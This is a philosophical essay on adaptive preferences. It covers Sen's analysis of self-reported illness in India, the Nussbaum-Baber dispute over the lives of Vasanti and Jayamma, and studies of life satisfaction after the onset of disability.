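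Elster also attacked utilitarianism, but he objected to the way the fox's new taste arose. Sen thinks it is often sensible to want less, and his argument doesn't depend on whether people do so unconsciously, so it also covers the woman who has been used to hunger all her life and never wanted more. It doesn't require anyone's ranking to have changed either, because Sen writes mainly about happiness, desires and how people perceive their own situation.

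A utilitarian might reply that if the farm worker really is content, nothing is wrong. Sen answers that illness and undernourishment are bad for a person whether or not she would say so. Surveys cannot settle that disagreement, since it is about what matters in a life, but they can help show whether people's accounts of their lives match their circumstances.

Sen takes people's perceptions seriously because he thinks they affect what people get. Members of a household cooperate to produce food, income and care, but their interests conflict when they share these out. A woman who gives little weight to her own well-being will tend to end up with a smaller share. Sen disagrees with scholars who concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply to a typical rural Indian woman because she might answer a question about her own welfare by describing how her family was doing. Such attitudes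 can change sharply when women take paid work or become involved in politics, and in the meantime they help to keep unequal customs going.

### The widows of Singur

In 1944, soon after a famine had devastated Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Calcutta surveyed the health of people around the village of Singur, including many widows and widowers. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did so, and none chose "indifferent". These figures come from a passage by Martha Nussbaum quoted in *The capabilities approach* (2014), a set of Pomona College course notes, which cite a 1984 essay by Sen as its source.

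Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, recalls the same result without percentages and emphasises the answer "indifferent", which was very common among widowers and almost absent among widows. This matters because "indifferent" is vague. A woman with a high fever has little doubt that she is ill, but whether she counts constant tiredness as indifferent health depends on what she thinks is normal.

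The figures alone do not show that the widows were in poor health. Nussbaum infers this from the general observation that widows tend to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. The widowers may also account for some of the gap. They had lost the women who cooked and cared for them, so they may have been unusually unwell or unusually ready to complain. India's National Sample Survey for 2004 found the opposite pattern among older people, with widows reporting about 13% more illness than widowers.

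### Not noticing, not reporting and not minding

Even if the widows of Singur were at least as ill as the widowers, they could have had several reasons for not saying so. Imagine that three widows, Asha, Meena and Lata, have anaemia, which makes them tired and short of breath, but all tell an interviewer that their health is good.

Asha has been tired since she was a girl, and so has every woman she knows. She thinks this is what being fifty feels like and doesn't realize she is ill. Meena knows something is wrong, but she lives with her brother-in-law, who is listening to the interview, and she doesn't want him to think of her as a burden. Lata knows she is anaemic and would readily admit it, but it no longer bothers her. Ten years ago she would have walked all day to see a doctor, but now she wouldn't get up to see one who came to her door.

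Only Lata's preference has changed. Asha would rather be well than ill, and would take iron tablets if someone explained what they were for. Meena already wants the tablets.

There is some evidence that cases like Meena's are common. Nussbaum observes in *Women and Human Development* that what women say in the presence of oppression is often very different from what they tell people they trust, or from what they do in secret. Many surveys also never ask the woman herself. In the 2014 round of the National Sample Survey, the head of the household usually answered for everyone. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) compared people who answered for themselves with people whose relatives answered for them. The odds of a reported illness (the chance of a report divided by the chance of no report) were about 1.7 times as high for people who answered for themselves,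 after adjusting for age, sex, education and other factors. This may partly be because sick people are more likely to be at home when the interviewer calls. But relatives probably also miss some illnesses, or leave them out.

Asha and Lata are harder to tell apart. Sen reported in 1992 that Indian women up to the age of 35 or 40 died at higher rates than men, yet typically reported no more illness, and sometimes much less. He attributed this partly to women's lack of education, which fits Asha, and partly to their acceptance of greater discomfort as a normal part of life, which could describe either woman. Women also used hospitals less than men, even in large cities. This may not show that they minded illness less, because girls also used hospitals less than boys, and a young girl does not usually decide whether she goes. Srinivasan and colleagues later found that the gap in reporting had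 reversed, with women reporting a little more illness than comparable men in 2014.

### Kerala and Bihar

Sen makes a similar argument about whole states in *Health* (2002), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. Kerala had the longest life expectancy in India, at about 74 years, and almost all its young people could read. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had a lower life expectancy and very poor schools and medical services, but one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Ranking India's states from least to most reported illness almost reversed their ranking by life expectancy. People in the United States reported the same diseases at higher rates than people in Kerala. Taken at face value, these reports would mean that Bihar was healthier than Kerala and Kerala was healthier than the United States.

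Sen's explanation is that seeing doctors regularly makes people healthier but also more aware of what is wrong with them. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in a village are ill but only 10 of them know it. A clinic opens, and after a few years only 25 people are ill, but 20 of them know it. Reported illness has doubled while actual illness has fallen by more than a third.

On this explanation, the people of Bihar, like Asha, take treatable symptoms to be normal because they have grown up among people who have the same symptoms and no doctor. The people of Kerala know more about their health, but do not necessarily care more about it. The comparison therefore supports Sen's claim that self-reports can understate deprivation, but gives little reason to think that deprivation changes what people prefer. Sen makes an exception for pain, nausea and similar sensations, since a doctor cannot sensibly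 tell a patient who says she is in pain that she is not.

Later data confirm that the pattern is old and stable. Srinivasan and colleagues found that Kerala had the highest rates of reported illness in both 1973–74 and 2014, in towns and in the countryside, while Bihar was well below the national average. But the order was roughly reversed for the average duration of illness, which was longest in Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, and short in Kerala. Perhaps, as Sen would expect, people in the poorer states mention only serious illnesses and ignore the brief ones that people in Kerala report. Or illnesses may last longer in the poorer states because fewer people get treatment.

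Kerala may also really have more illness, because people there live longer and older people are ill more often. In a 2002 study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, Dilip found that the odds of illness were about four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. But *Health* notes that Kerala also has the highest rates among people of the same age, so age cannot be the full explanation. Good medical care could also raise the rate at any given age by keeping alive more people with long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Chronic disease could explain part of the difference, but if it explained most of it, one would expect illnesses in Kerala to last a long time, and on average they are short.

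Dilip's study also partly supports Sen. Within Kerala, people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest-spending ones. Dilip concluded that differences in access to health care, and in people's capacity to seek it, could create artificial differences in reported illness.

### Do less educated Indians report less illness?

If deprivation makes people overlook their illnesses, one might expect people with little education to report fewer of them. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), using the National Family Health Survey of 1998–99 and the National Sample Surveys of 1995–96 and 2004. The four outcomes were self-reports of any illness, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the last year, and poor overall health.

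On all four, people with no education reported more ill health than people with the most. Srinivasan and colleagues give the odds ratios, which divide the odds for people with no education by the odds for the most educated. The ratio was 1.49 for any illness, about 2.5 for sickness in the last 15 days and about 1.5 for sickness in the last year. If 10 in 100 of the most educated people report an illness, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that about 14 in 100 of those with no education do. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what people in poor countries say about their health.

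Srinivasan and colleagues got a similar result from the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people. People educated beyond secondary school had 0.59 times the odds of a recent illness compared with people with no schooling. The survey also asked people over 60 to rate their own health. Those who could not move about freely had 11 times the odds of rating it as poor, so these ratings do vary with something an outsider could check.

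These results are strong evidence against the simple idea that disadvantaged people do not perceive or report illness. But they are compatible with Sen's comparison of states, as the invented figures below show.

| | Educated people who report illness | Uneducated people who report illness | Share of people who are educated | All people who report illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 15% | 30% | 60% | 21% |
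| State B | 5% | 15% | 40% | 11% |

In both states, uneducated people report more illness than educated people. Yet state A, which is better educated, reports almost twice as much illness as state B. This could happen if living near good clinics makes everyone more aware of illness, whatever their schooling. Sen largely gives this kind of explanation in *Health*, since he writes about people who grow up in communities with many diseases and few medical facilities.

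The education test can also miss a lot of under-reporting. Suppose 30 in 100 uneducated people are ill, compared with 10 in 100 educated people. If the uneducated report only half of their illnesses and the educated report all of theirs, surveys will record 15 in 100 uneducated people as ill and 10 in 100 educated people. The uneducated would report less illness than the educated only if they left out more than two thirds of theirs.

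It would be better to question people and then have doctors examine them. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had established how answers to health surveys relate to clinical diagnoses. They also mention a cheaper method suggested by Prinja et al., which uses vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary patients). If people in Bihar consistently rate the same imaginary patient as healthier than people in Kerala do, the two groups probably judge their own health by different standards too.

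The wording of the question also affects how much illness people report. In the 1950s, India's national surveys counted people as ill if, for example, they had spent at least a day in bed or could not carry on with their normal activities. From the early 1960s, the surveys counted anyone who felt ill, which leaves more room for differences in what people regard as normal.

### What a program would infer from requests for care

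Suppose a health department trains a program on past complaints and requests to estimate how much people want medical care, then uses it to decide where to send its mobile clinics. Asha, Meena and Lata have never asked for care, so the program gives all three a low score, as it would a woman in perfect health.

The program is wrong about Asha and Meena, who would both welcome treatment, but the department would need different data to correct each mistake. The department could offer Asha a blood test and explain the result, after which she would probably ask for tablets. A test would not help Meena, who already knows that she is ill. She needs someone to ask her in private, because the program cannot infer what she wants from her brother-in-law's answers. Lata's low score accurately estimates her present preference. Sen's objection in her case is that this preference is a poor measure of how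 well she is doing.

If the department offered all three women a free test and treatment in private, and explained what anaemia does, Asha and Meena would probably accept and Lata would refuse. The offer would be a useful check, but a refusal would not prove that a woman had stopped minding her illness. She might distrust the doctor or be unable to take time off work.

If Sen is right about the effect of seeing doctors, the program could also make its errors worse. It sends clinics to districts where people complain a lot. The clinics make people there more aware of their ailments, so they ask for more care, and the program sends more clinics. Districts like Asha's get none, and people there go on thinking their symptoms are normal. A program designed to reduce complaints could do even more harm, because closing clinics might eventually reduce them.

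The department could limit this problem by also using data that do not depend on what people ask for, such as death rates and blood tests. It should still use people's own reports, since a blood test will not detect a migraine and the Indian surveys suggest that self-reports contain information about health. With both kinds of data, it could learn that Lata is anaemic and that she does not want treatment. It would then have to decide how much weight to give her refusal.

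## Nussbaum's two working women and the dispute over them

Martha Nussbaum's theory implies that the health department should let Lata refuse treatment but should not count her refusal as a reason to close the clinic. Nussbaum defends this kind of conclusion largely through the lives of two Indian women, Vasanti and Jayamma, who both put up for years with being treated in ways that most readers will think unfair. Other philosophers have examined the same two lives and found nothing wrong with what either woman wanted.

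### Vasanti and Jayamma

In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes meeting Vasanti in Ahmedabad, a textile city in western India. Vasanti was in her early thirties. Her husband had spent the household's money on gambling and drink. When it ran out, he had a vasectomy for the money the local government paid men to have one, so she had no children who might have supported her later. He also beat her, and she stayed with him for years.

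Vasanti wanted the violence to end and wanted more control over her income. She thought abuse was bad but also something wives had to bear. She could not read, had no training for a job, and had little reason to think her own family would take her back. In *What Makes Life Good?*, a later retelling in The Nation, Nussbaum writes that women like Vasanti often become homeless and can support themselves only by selling sex.

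Vasanti was lucky that her brothers let her live in the family's shop, where she slept on the floor and earned a little by making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. They also lent her money for a second machine. She disliked depending on them, so she repaid them with a loan from the bank of the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an organisation of poor working women. By the time Nussbaum met her, she was earning 500 rupees a month and had two savings accounts. She and a friend also helped other women report violent husbands to the police.

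Jayamma lived in a squatters' settlement in Trivandrum, Kerala. For about forty-five years she carried bricks at a kiln, 500 to 700 a day, twenty at a time on a plank on her head. She never earned more than five rupees a day. Men usually carried bricks for a while and then moved on to moulding them or loading the kiln, which was lighter work for up to twice the pay. Women never got the chance to learn either skill. But the kiln offered steadier work than farms or building sites, and Jayamma could bring her children. Her husband spent most of his earnings on himself, so she supported the family. She also did the housework, and she did not protest about any of this, at work or at home.

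Less changed for Jayamma. By her mid-sixties she could no longer carry bricks, her husband had died, and her sons refused to support her. The village office denied her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma had learned to demand things from the government and the health service, and thinks this change is permanent. But the better jobs at the kiln were never open to her.

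It is unclear what Jayamma thought about her work, because Nussbaum describes her attitude in two ways. In the chapter on adaptive preferences, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma did not think the division of labour at the kiln was bad, but in the introduction she writes that Jayamma felt she had a bad deal and saw no way of changing it. If the first description is right, Jayamma had stopped noticing the unfairness, whereas the second implies that she noticed it but saw no point in complaining.

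There is little other evidence about Jayamma's views, since Nussbaum spoke to her through a translator and found that she didn't seem interested in talking. But Jayamma did explain why she would not work as a domestic servant. Her community thought it shameful, and she added that a servant's alliance is "with a class that is your enemy". Someone who says this has at least some idea that others are treating her unfairly.

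### A list of capabilities

Nussbaum uses the two women to argue against subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and that a society should be guided by some total of them. If Jayamma accepts her low wage, a welfarist has no reason to say that anyone should raise it. Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that what people want does not matter because it is such a poor guide to what is good. A platonist would not care whether Vasanti was pleased with her new life.

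Nussbaum's alternative is a version of the capability approach, which Sen pioneered in economics. This approach judges how people are doing by their capabilities. For example, someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who cannot afford food may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished. Nussbaum explains that Sen uses capabilities mainly to compare people's quality of life and has never listed the most important ones.

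Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, including a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity (which covers safety from assault), practical reason, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. In her view, governments owe every citizen a threshold level of each capability and may not leave some people below a threshold to make others richer. Her account does not cover how to divide what is left once everyone is above the thresholds. Baber objects that the list is also little help when resources are scarce. Someone in a rich country may think 85 years is a normal lifespan, but the money needed to keep people alive that long might do more good in countries where most die younger.

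Nussbaum's list deals bluntly with adaptive preferences. Suppose a government asks women whether it should pay for girls' schools, and many say that girls don't need them. Nussbaum would not count a preference against schooling that came from habit, but she would count a preference for schooling even if it also came from habit. She thinks some such asymmetry is unavoidable. A feudal peasant who gives up on political equality and a short man who gives up on professional basketball have both stopped wanting something they could not get, so Elster's theory treats them alike. Nussbaum argues that to explain why only the peasant's change is regrettable, we have to say that people have a right to political equality but no right to be basketball stars.

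A welfarist might hope to avoid this by correcting people's mistakes instead. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that society should satisfy people's "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Nussbaum points out that the last condition leaves much unstated. Vasanti was frightened of her husband and Jayamma was used to men controlling the money, so presumably neither was in the right state of mind. But if a person's preferences are true only when she is free from fear, lives among equals and has a sense of her own worth, then Harsanyi has built much of the list into his procedure.

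SEWA's training videos show poor women doing new things, such as serving as health workers, and give the poor women who watch them the confidence to try the same. Different videos might teach those viewers to stay indoors and expect beatings. Both kinds would change what the women wanted, but Nussbaum thinks we call only the first change an improvement because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good.

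This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to correct preferences without making value judgments, but it doesn't show that we always need a list. Vasanti's most important mistake was about whether her family would take her in, and we can correct that without a theory of human dignity.

### Informed desire

Nussbaum still gives people's desires some role in justifying her list of capabilities. She revised it after discussions with scholars from different cultures and with women's groups, under conditions meant to prevent intimidation. If well-informed people who are not afraid agree on the list, that is evidence that it is good. Their agreement also suggests that a political system based on it will be stable, which Nussbaum counts as part of the list's justification. She thinks desires deserve some respect for their own sake too. If most people, over a long period, did not want these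 capabilities, one important political reason for providing them would disappear.

Nussbaum's main evidence is that people who gain these capabilities do not want to lose them. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she talked with women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. At first they had not protested or thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme set out to raise their awareness, they began to ask for clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Asked what had changed most, they said, "We are cleaner now." They would not choose to go back, and neither would women who have learned to read. Nussbaum takes this as a sign of learning rather than habit. Elster would draw the same conclusion if the farm labourer still preferred the city after returning to the farm.

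Nussbaum argues that returning to a traditional life, as some women do, is different from giving up a capability. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted that she had stopped wearing a veil, but she did not want women to lose the choice. When a political lobby asked her to support compulsory veiling, she vehemently opposed it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also get used to good things. To apply Elster's check properly, someone would have to take the clean water away and see whether the women eventually stopped wanting it, which would be cruel. Nussbaum raises a related worry, that any government could defend its policies by pointing to desires those policies had produced. She grants that this would be a powerful objection if people's desires were entirely adaptive. A simpler explanation for why the women did not want to go back is that they had wanted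 clean water all along.

### Making the best of a bad situation

Baber defends the simpler explanation, and applies it to Vasanti and Jayamma too. Baber thinks they ranked their options roughly as follows.

| Rank | Vasanti | Jayamma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A home and no beatings | A better job and no frustration |
| 2 | A home and occasional beatings | Her current job and no frustration |
| 3 | No beatings and no home | Her current job and constant frustration |

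Each woman settled for her second choice because she thought her first was impossible. Vasanti's belief was reasonable but wrong, and Jayamma's was right. Neither woman's ranking is strange. Jayamma spared herself the misery of being angry about something she couldn't change. Baber makes a milder version of Vasanti's trade-off when she turns down summer teaching and earns less, but that doesn't mean she likes having less money.

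Baber also thinks the women's low expectations were well reasoned, because people sensibly judge their prospects by what has happened to others like them. A poor woman may be pessimistic because she has seen many people work hard and stay poor, which may puzzle middle-class people who grew up hearing that they could be anything. On this account, the women in the Andhra Pradesh programme found out that things could improve and decided that it was now worth asking, rather than acquiring new preferences.

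Baber accepts that preferences sometimes do adapt, as in a 1973 case where robbers held several employees hostage in a Stockholm bank. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the Swedish prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. Baber argues that the hostages' preferences had changed because they were not eager to escape when they had the chance, whereas the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options once they believed those options were real. Even this example is open to doubt, since a hostage who expected the police to storm the vault might have thought she would be safer with the robbers.

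If Baber is right, aid should consist of money and public goods such as roads, electricity and policing, and programmes that try to change how women think are a waste. In 2017, Baber cited an emerging consensus in favour of cash transfers. But evidence that cash works well would not settle the dispute about preferences, because money may be the most useful thing to give someone even if her preferences are adaptive.

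Baber's account has more trouble with women who seem to endorse their own mistreatment. In one global survey, at least a third of women in 19 countries agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Baber suggests that many of them were only reporting the local rules and did not know that other communities had different ones. In Nigeria, the share of women who thought such beatings were all right fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber infers that people who learn about other ways of life often find they prefer them.

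But suppose a woman sincerely believes that a disobedient wife deserves a beating, then hears that other people reject this and comes to reject it too. It seems more natural to say she changed her mind than that she had disagreed all along. If we describe every such change as the discovery of an old preference, evidence against Baber's view becomes very hard to find. Baber also reports that in many of the countries studied, women with paid work were at least as likely to justify wife-beating as women without it. This is some evidence against the idea that women put up with violence only because they have nowhere to go, although a small wage may not pay for a home.

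### If a better job appeared tomorrow

Suppose that while Jayamma was still carrying bricks, the kiln's owner had announced that women could now train as moulders and earn the same as men. Baber thinks Jayamma would have taken the job as soon as she was convinced the offer was real. Baber allows that convincing her might take time, because people whose lives have always been hard are sceptical of promises.

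Nussbaum would hardly expect Jayamma to turn down double pay forever. But Nussbaum thinks that women like Jayamma had to see first that their situation was bad, and then that they had a right to a better one. This suggests that some women would hold back from taking a moulding job even if they trusted the owner. They might say that moulding is men's work, or feel that they had no right to take a job that a man expected to get.

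Both views therefore predict some hesitation, but they differ about what would end it. In an example with invented figures, three groups of 100 women work at similar kilns.

| What the women are offered | Applicants if they only lack good options | Applicants if they must also feel entitled |
|---|---|---|
| The owner announces that women may train as moulders | 20 | 10 |
| He also signs a contract and pays a month's wages in advance | 80 | 40 |
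| He does all this, and the women attend meetings about equal treatment at work | 80 | 80 |

The second row matters most. If nearly all the women who want the job apply once they have a contract, Baber is right about most of them. If meetings about equal treatment bring in many more, Nussbaum is right that a good offer was not enough. The researchers would have to keep practical information out of the meetings. If a woman hears there that moulders at another kiln kept their jobs, she has learned something about her chances, and Baber would also expect that to make her keener. The researchers would also have to find out whether husbands had forbidden some women to apply, because the job was never really open to those women.

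Nobody seems to have run this experiment on brick carriers. The programme in Andhra Pradesh can't replace it, because it gave women new information and, at the same time, a new idea of what they were entitled to. The two life stories are only partial tests.

Vasanti's story fits Baber's account well, because Vasanti left when she had somewhere to go. Nussbaum says that Vasanti was especially inclined to accept the abuse before the vasectomy, while she still hoped for children, so she also left after losing one of her reasons to stay. But Nussbaum agrees that Vasanti always wanted the violence to end, describes her adaptation as the shallowest of the cases, and wonders whether "preference" is the right word for her willingness to put up with it. Vasanti later learned to think of herself as someone with rights, but this new belief need not have changed how she ranked a home with beatings against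 one without.

Vasanti's attitude to school is more puzzling. She was clever but could not read, and Nussbaum says she did not even seem to want to go to school. If one had opened next door, she might well have ignored it, which looks like adaptation. But Nussbaum also notes that Vasanti did not see how education would give her a better life, and that many SEWA members learn to read quickly once they see women working as bank tellers and union organisers. So it matters how we describe the option, because Vasanti might have refused a place at school but accepted one that led to a job in a bank.

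The best evidence for Nussbaum may be that Jayamma educated only her sons. Many Indian parents have practical reasons to do this, because sons can earn more and a daughter's income usually goes to her husband's family. But Nussbaum points out that women in Kerala frequently support their mothers, while men frequently do not. Jayamma's daughters turned out to be more willing to help her than her sons were, but they had few skills to do it with. She seems to have chosen badly when she had a better option, perhaps because she accepted that school was for boys. Baber could reply that Jayamma simply guessed wrong about which of her children would look after her.

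In a footnote, Nussbaum suggests a way to bring the two views closer. The economist Gary Becker had observed that women and members of minorities often invest too little in their education because they grew up believing they could not do certain things. Nussbaum comments that false beliefs distort such a woman's specific preference for little schooling but leave her general preference for a good life intact. Baber could accept almost all of this, but the two would still disagree about women who hold back without any false belief about their prospects. Only an offer that women can trust is likely to reveal how many such women there are. A program that learned from the kiln's old records would find that women never worked as moulders, but it could not learn from this which women wanted to.

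### Khader's conversations and Dorsey's doubts

Jayamma did refuse to become a servant when she had no income, though she could probably have found such work, and she would presumably have refused again the next day. By Baber's standard this was a real preference. An outsider might call it an adaptive preference in Khader's sense, since it left her without an income and she had formed it in poverty, under a strict caste system.

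On Khader's account, as Robeyns explains on LibreTexts, an aid worker who suspects that people have adaptive preferences should first try to understand, together with them, how those preferences affect their flourishing. If the suspicion still seems justified, they look for a way forward together. Khader presumes that people would not endorse such preferences under better conditions, so the aid worker can ask them whether this is true as well as argue that it is. A conversation with Jayamma would soon have brought up her views about class and the shame of being a servant. She may have been giving up income for dignity, and Khader expects outsiders to misread such trade-offs, as well as unfamiliar ways of living. Someone who saw Hamida Khala's wish to wear a veil as proof of oppression might never have learned that she opposed forcing it on anyone.

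In such conversations, a woman who hopes for a loan may tell the aid worker what she thinks the aid worker wants to hear. Somebody also still has to decide what basic flourishing includes. Khader thinks Nussbaum's way of drawing up the list is elitist, according to Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014). But leaving the list to the people concerned is risky because, as Robeyns notes on LibreTexts, a group always taught to expect little may leave things off it.

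The philosopher Dale Dorsey doubts that these cases require a special category of adaptive preferences. He argues that a preference does not deserve less weight just because it is adaptive. Suppose two women would rather carry bricks than mould them because they wrongly believe that wet clay causes a skin disease. One picked up this belief after the kiln refused to train her, and the other read it in a newspaper. The truth would help them equally. If instead they both know the facts and simply like carrying bricks, it is hard to see why we should respect only the second woman's preference. On this view, the wrong at Jayamma's kiln was discrimination against women, which would have been wrong whatever she had come to want.

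This seems largely right about what makes a preference a bad guide. But the history of a preference can be useful evidence. Someone who has never been allowed to mould bricks is more likely to be wrong about what the work is like than someone who has tried it. An observer can treat signs of adaptation as a reason to check for mistakes without assuming there are any.

All four philosophers could agree that the kiln should open its better jobs to women. They differ about a woman who knows she could have such a job and still turns it down. Dorsey would give her choice the same weight as anyone else's, and so would Baber, provided she was fully informed. Khader would want to ask her about her refusal if it left her very badly off. Nussbaum would let her refuse, but would not accept her refusal as a reason to close the job to other women.

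### The charge of paternalism

Critics often ask what right philosophers have to tell poor women what is good for them. Nussbaum's main answer is that her list contains opportunities that no one has to use. A woman who has the right to vote can stay at home on election day. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum claims only that this avoids the problem "to some extent". Her caution is justified because the government will build a school for girls even if a woman, who is free to keep her opinion, thinks girls should not go to school.

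Nussbaum also argues that taking preferences as they are is not neutral. She quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote that men wanted their wives to obey willingly, so they used the whole of girls' education to teach them that women should submit. If Mill was right, a government that counts women's willingness as a reason to leave the law alone lets men benefit from what they taught. This is a good reason not to treat existing preferences as final, but it does not show that Nussbaum's list should replace them.

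Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state using the list might fail to show. The first is letting people live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum does by not forcing anyone to use a capability. The second is recognising that people's preferences have value even when they conflict with the list. A nun, for example, might see no value in political power for herself or anyone else. The state would leave her in peace, but its official position would be that her view was a defect caused by something in her past. Nussbaum's later work presents the list as something that people with very different ideas of a good life can agree on for political purposes. Terlazzo replies that Nussbaum's idea of an adaptive preference still depends on the older assumption that some things are good for people whether they want them or not.

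Baber finds the diagnosis insulting even if nobody acts on it, because it makes poor women out to be psychologically damaged. Baber also complains that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what she believed her rights were. Nussbaum points out that oppressed people have made the same diagnosis themselves. Jawaharlal Nehru, who later became India's first prime minister, wrote in a British prison that Indians had developed the mentality of a good country-house servant, whose greatest ambition was promotion to the upper rooms. He said this because he wanted it to change. But Nehru was writing about his own people, including himself, and a visitor who says the same about a woman she has met through a translator knows much less about her. Nussbaum gets better support from Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made videos for SEWA and said that women like her gained confidence from seeing others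 do something brave and new.

Saying that women are free to refuse may also be too easy an answer to the charge. Robeyns observes on LibreTexts that a woman may have a real opportunity and not take it because she thinks it is not for people like her. If we look only at her opportunities, we will record this as a free choice. Nussbaum can reply that a full capability requires the inner ability to do something as well as the outer chance, so a woman who could not bring herself to apply for the moulding job does not yet have the capability. But then an official has to decide whether a particular woman is unable to apply or just doesn't want to, and the emphasis on opportunities was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

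## Contentment with disability and whose judgement counts

Suppose Ruth, a keen hill walker, loses the use of her legs in a car accident at thirty. Five years later she tells a friend that she has a good life. She has joined a choir and would now rather sing than walk in the hills. Her friend assumes she is making the best of a tragedy. Ruth's preference has changed to fit her options, so it is adaptive in the broad sense. But unlike her friend, Ruth has lived both with and without a disability, so it would be odd to treat the friend as the better judge.

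Many disabled people give accounts like Ruth's. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) reports interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Among those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect such lives to be undesirable. Nearly half gave a less favourable answer, so the interviews do not show that disability makes no difference.

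People who work with disabled patients misjudge them too. The Independent Living Institute describes a 1990 study of people in rehabilitation after spinal cord injuries. The patients rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, but hospital staff consistently thought they were more depressed.

Most studies find that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower with certain disabilities, according to a 2023 review by Avram Hiller cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). This corrects some disability scholars' conclusion that disabled people are about as satisfied as everyone else. Hiller also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives.

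### How far satisfaction recovers

Panel surveys interview the same people year after year, and some of those people become disabled along the way. The surveys can therefore show whether someone's satisfaction fell and recovered or never fell, which a single interview can't. Two well-known analyses of the same British panel reached different conclusions.

The psychologist Richard Lucas studied that panel and a German one. He tracked the Germans for about seven years on either side of the onset of disability, and the British for about three and a half years before it and five years after, according to The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*. Satisfaction dropped substantially and did not return to its old level, even after Lucas allowed for changes in work and income.

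Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found much more recovery. They studied people too disabled to work, and called a disability severe if it prevented at least one everyday activity, such as dressing or climbing stairs. The table gives their main estimates of the loss of life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Disability | Loss at onset | Loss after three years | Share recovered |
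|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | about 50% |
| Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | just over 30% |

Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that the disagreement comes from the statistical method. Suppose Tom rated his life at 4 before he became disabled, 3 in the first year and 3.5 three years later. Ann has just become disabled and has gone from 6 to 5. If we compare Tom with Ann, he has been disabled for longer and is less satisfied, so time seems to make things worse. If we compare Tom with his own past, he has recovered half of what he lost. The estimates in the table compare people with their own past. When they used a method that also compares different people, which they think is closer to Lucas's, the recovery disappeared.

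There is a good reason to compare people who become disabled with their own past rather than with other people. In a small group that Oswald and Powdthavee followed closely, people who became disabled had averaged about 4.8 in the two years beforehand, compared with about 5.3 for people without disabilities. Some were probably already ill or poor, and comparing them with other people can make those earlier disadvantages look like lasting effects of disability.

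Newer studies have not settled the matter. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, studied 9,543 people in a later British panel who developed a long-standing illness or disability, and found a large drop that partly faded. Poole's doctoral thesis (2022) used the same panel and also compared people with their own past. It found that changes in well-being depended most on how severe the disability was, and that even short-term disabilities, if severe, lowered satisfaction by about half a point out of 7 in the first year. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from differences in how severe the disabilities in each sample were.

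Results from other countries are mixed as well. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) found that working-age German men adapted over time. *Testing the Buffering Effect of Social Relationships in a Prospective Study* (Lucas and Chopik, 2021) found a large fall in satisfaction among Australians, and the fall was no smaller for those who had more social support beforehand. It seems safe to say that many people regain some of their lost satisfaction, that people with severe disabilities often regain less, and that complete recovery is not typical.

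### What changes when someone adapts

These studies measure satisfaction, which can recover without any change in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several processes that researchers group together as adaptation to disability. Ruth may learn skills that actually improve her life, such as driving with hand controls. She may get used to discomfort or stop comparing herself with her old walking club. Or she may change her goals, as she did when she came to prefer singing. Only the change of goals is clearly an adaptive preference.

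She may also have changed how she uses the scale. A person might give her life a 7 and mean "a 7, considering that I can't walk". Oswald and Powdthavee reply that long-standing disability continued to lower people's scores, which would be surprising if people had completely reset their standards. People may still have partly reset them, but Oswald and Powdthavee found a similar recovery in a questionnaire on psychological distress, which gives some reason to think that people really feel better.

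In Stockel's results, life satisfaction recovered more than people's ratings of their own health did. If people had forgotten what good health was like, as Sen feared of the poor in Bihar, one might expect their health ratings to recover just as much. Many seem to know that their health is still worse and to have become more content anyway.

### Barnes's charge of circularity

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss the testimony of disabled people like Ruth, who says that her life is good and that she values it as it is. A sceptic replies that Ruth has adapted to a bad situation, so her word counts for little. But the sceptic cannot show that her situation is bad simply by saying that disability makes lives worse, because that assumes the very claim her testimony was supposed to help us assess.

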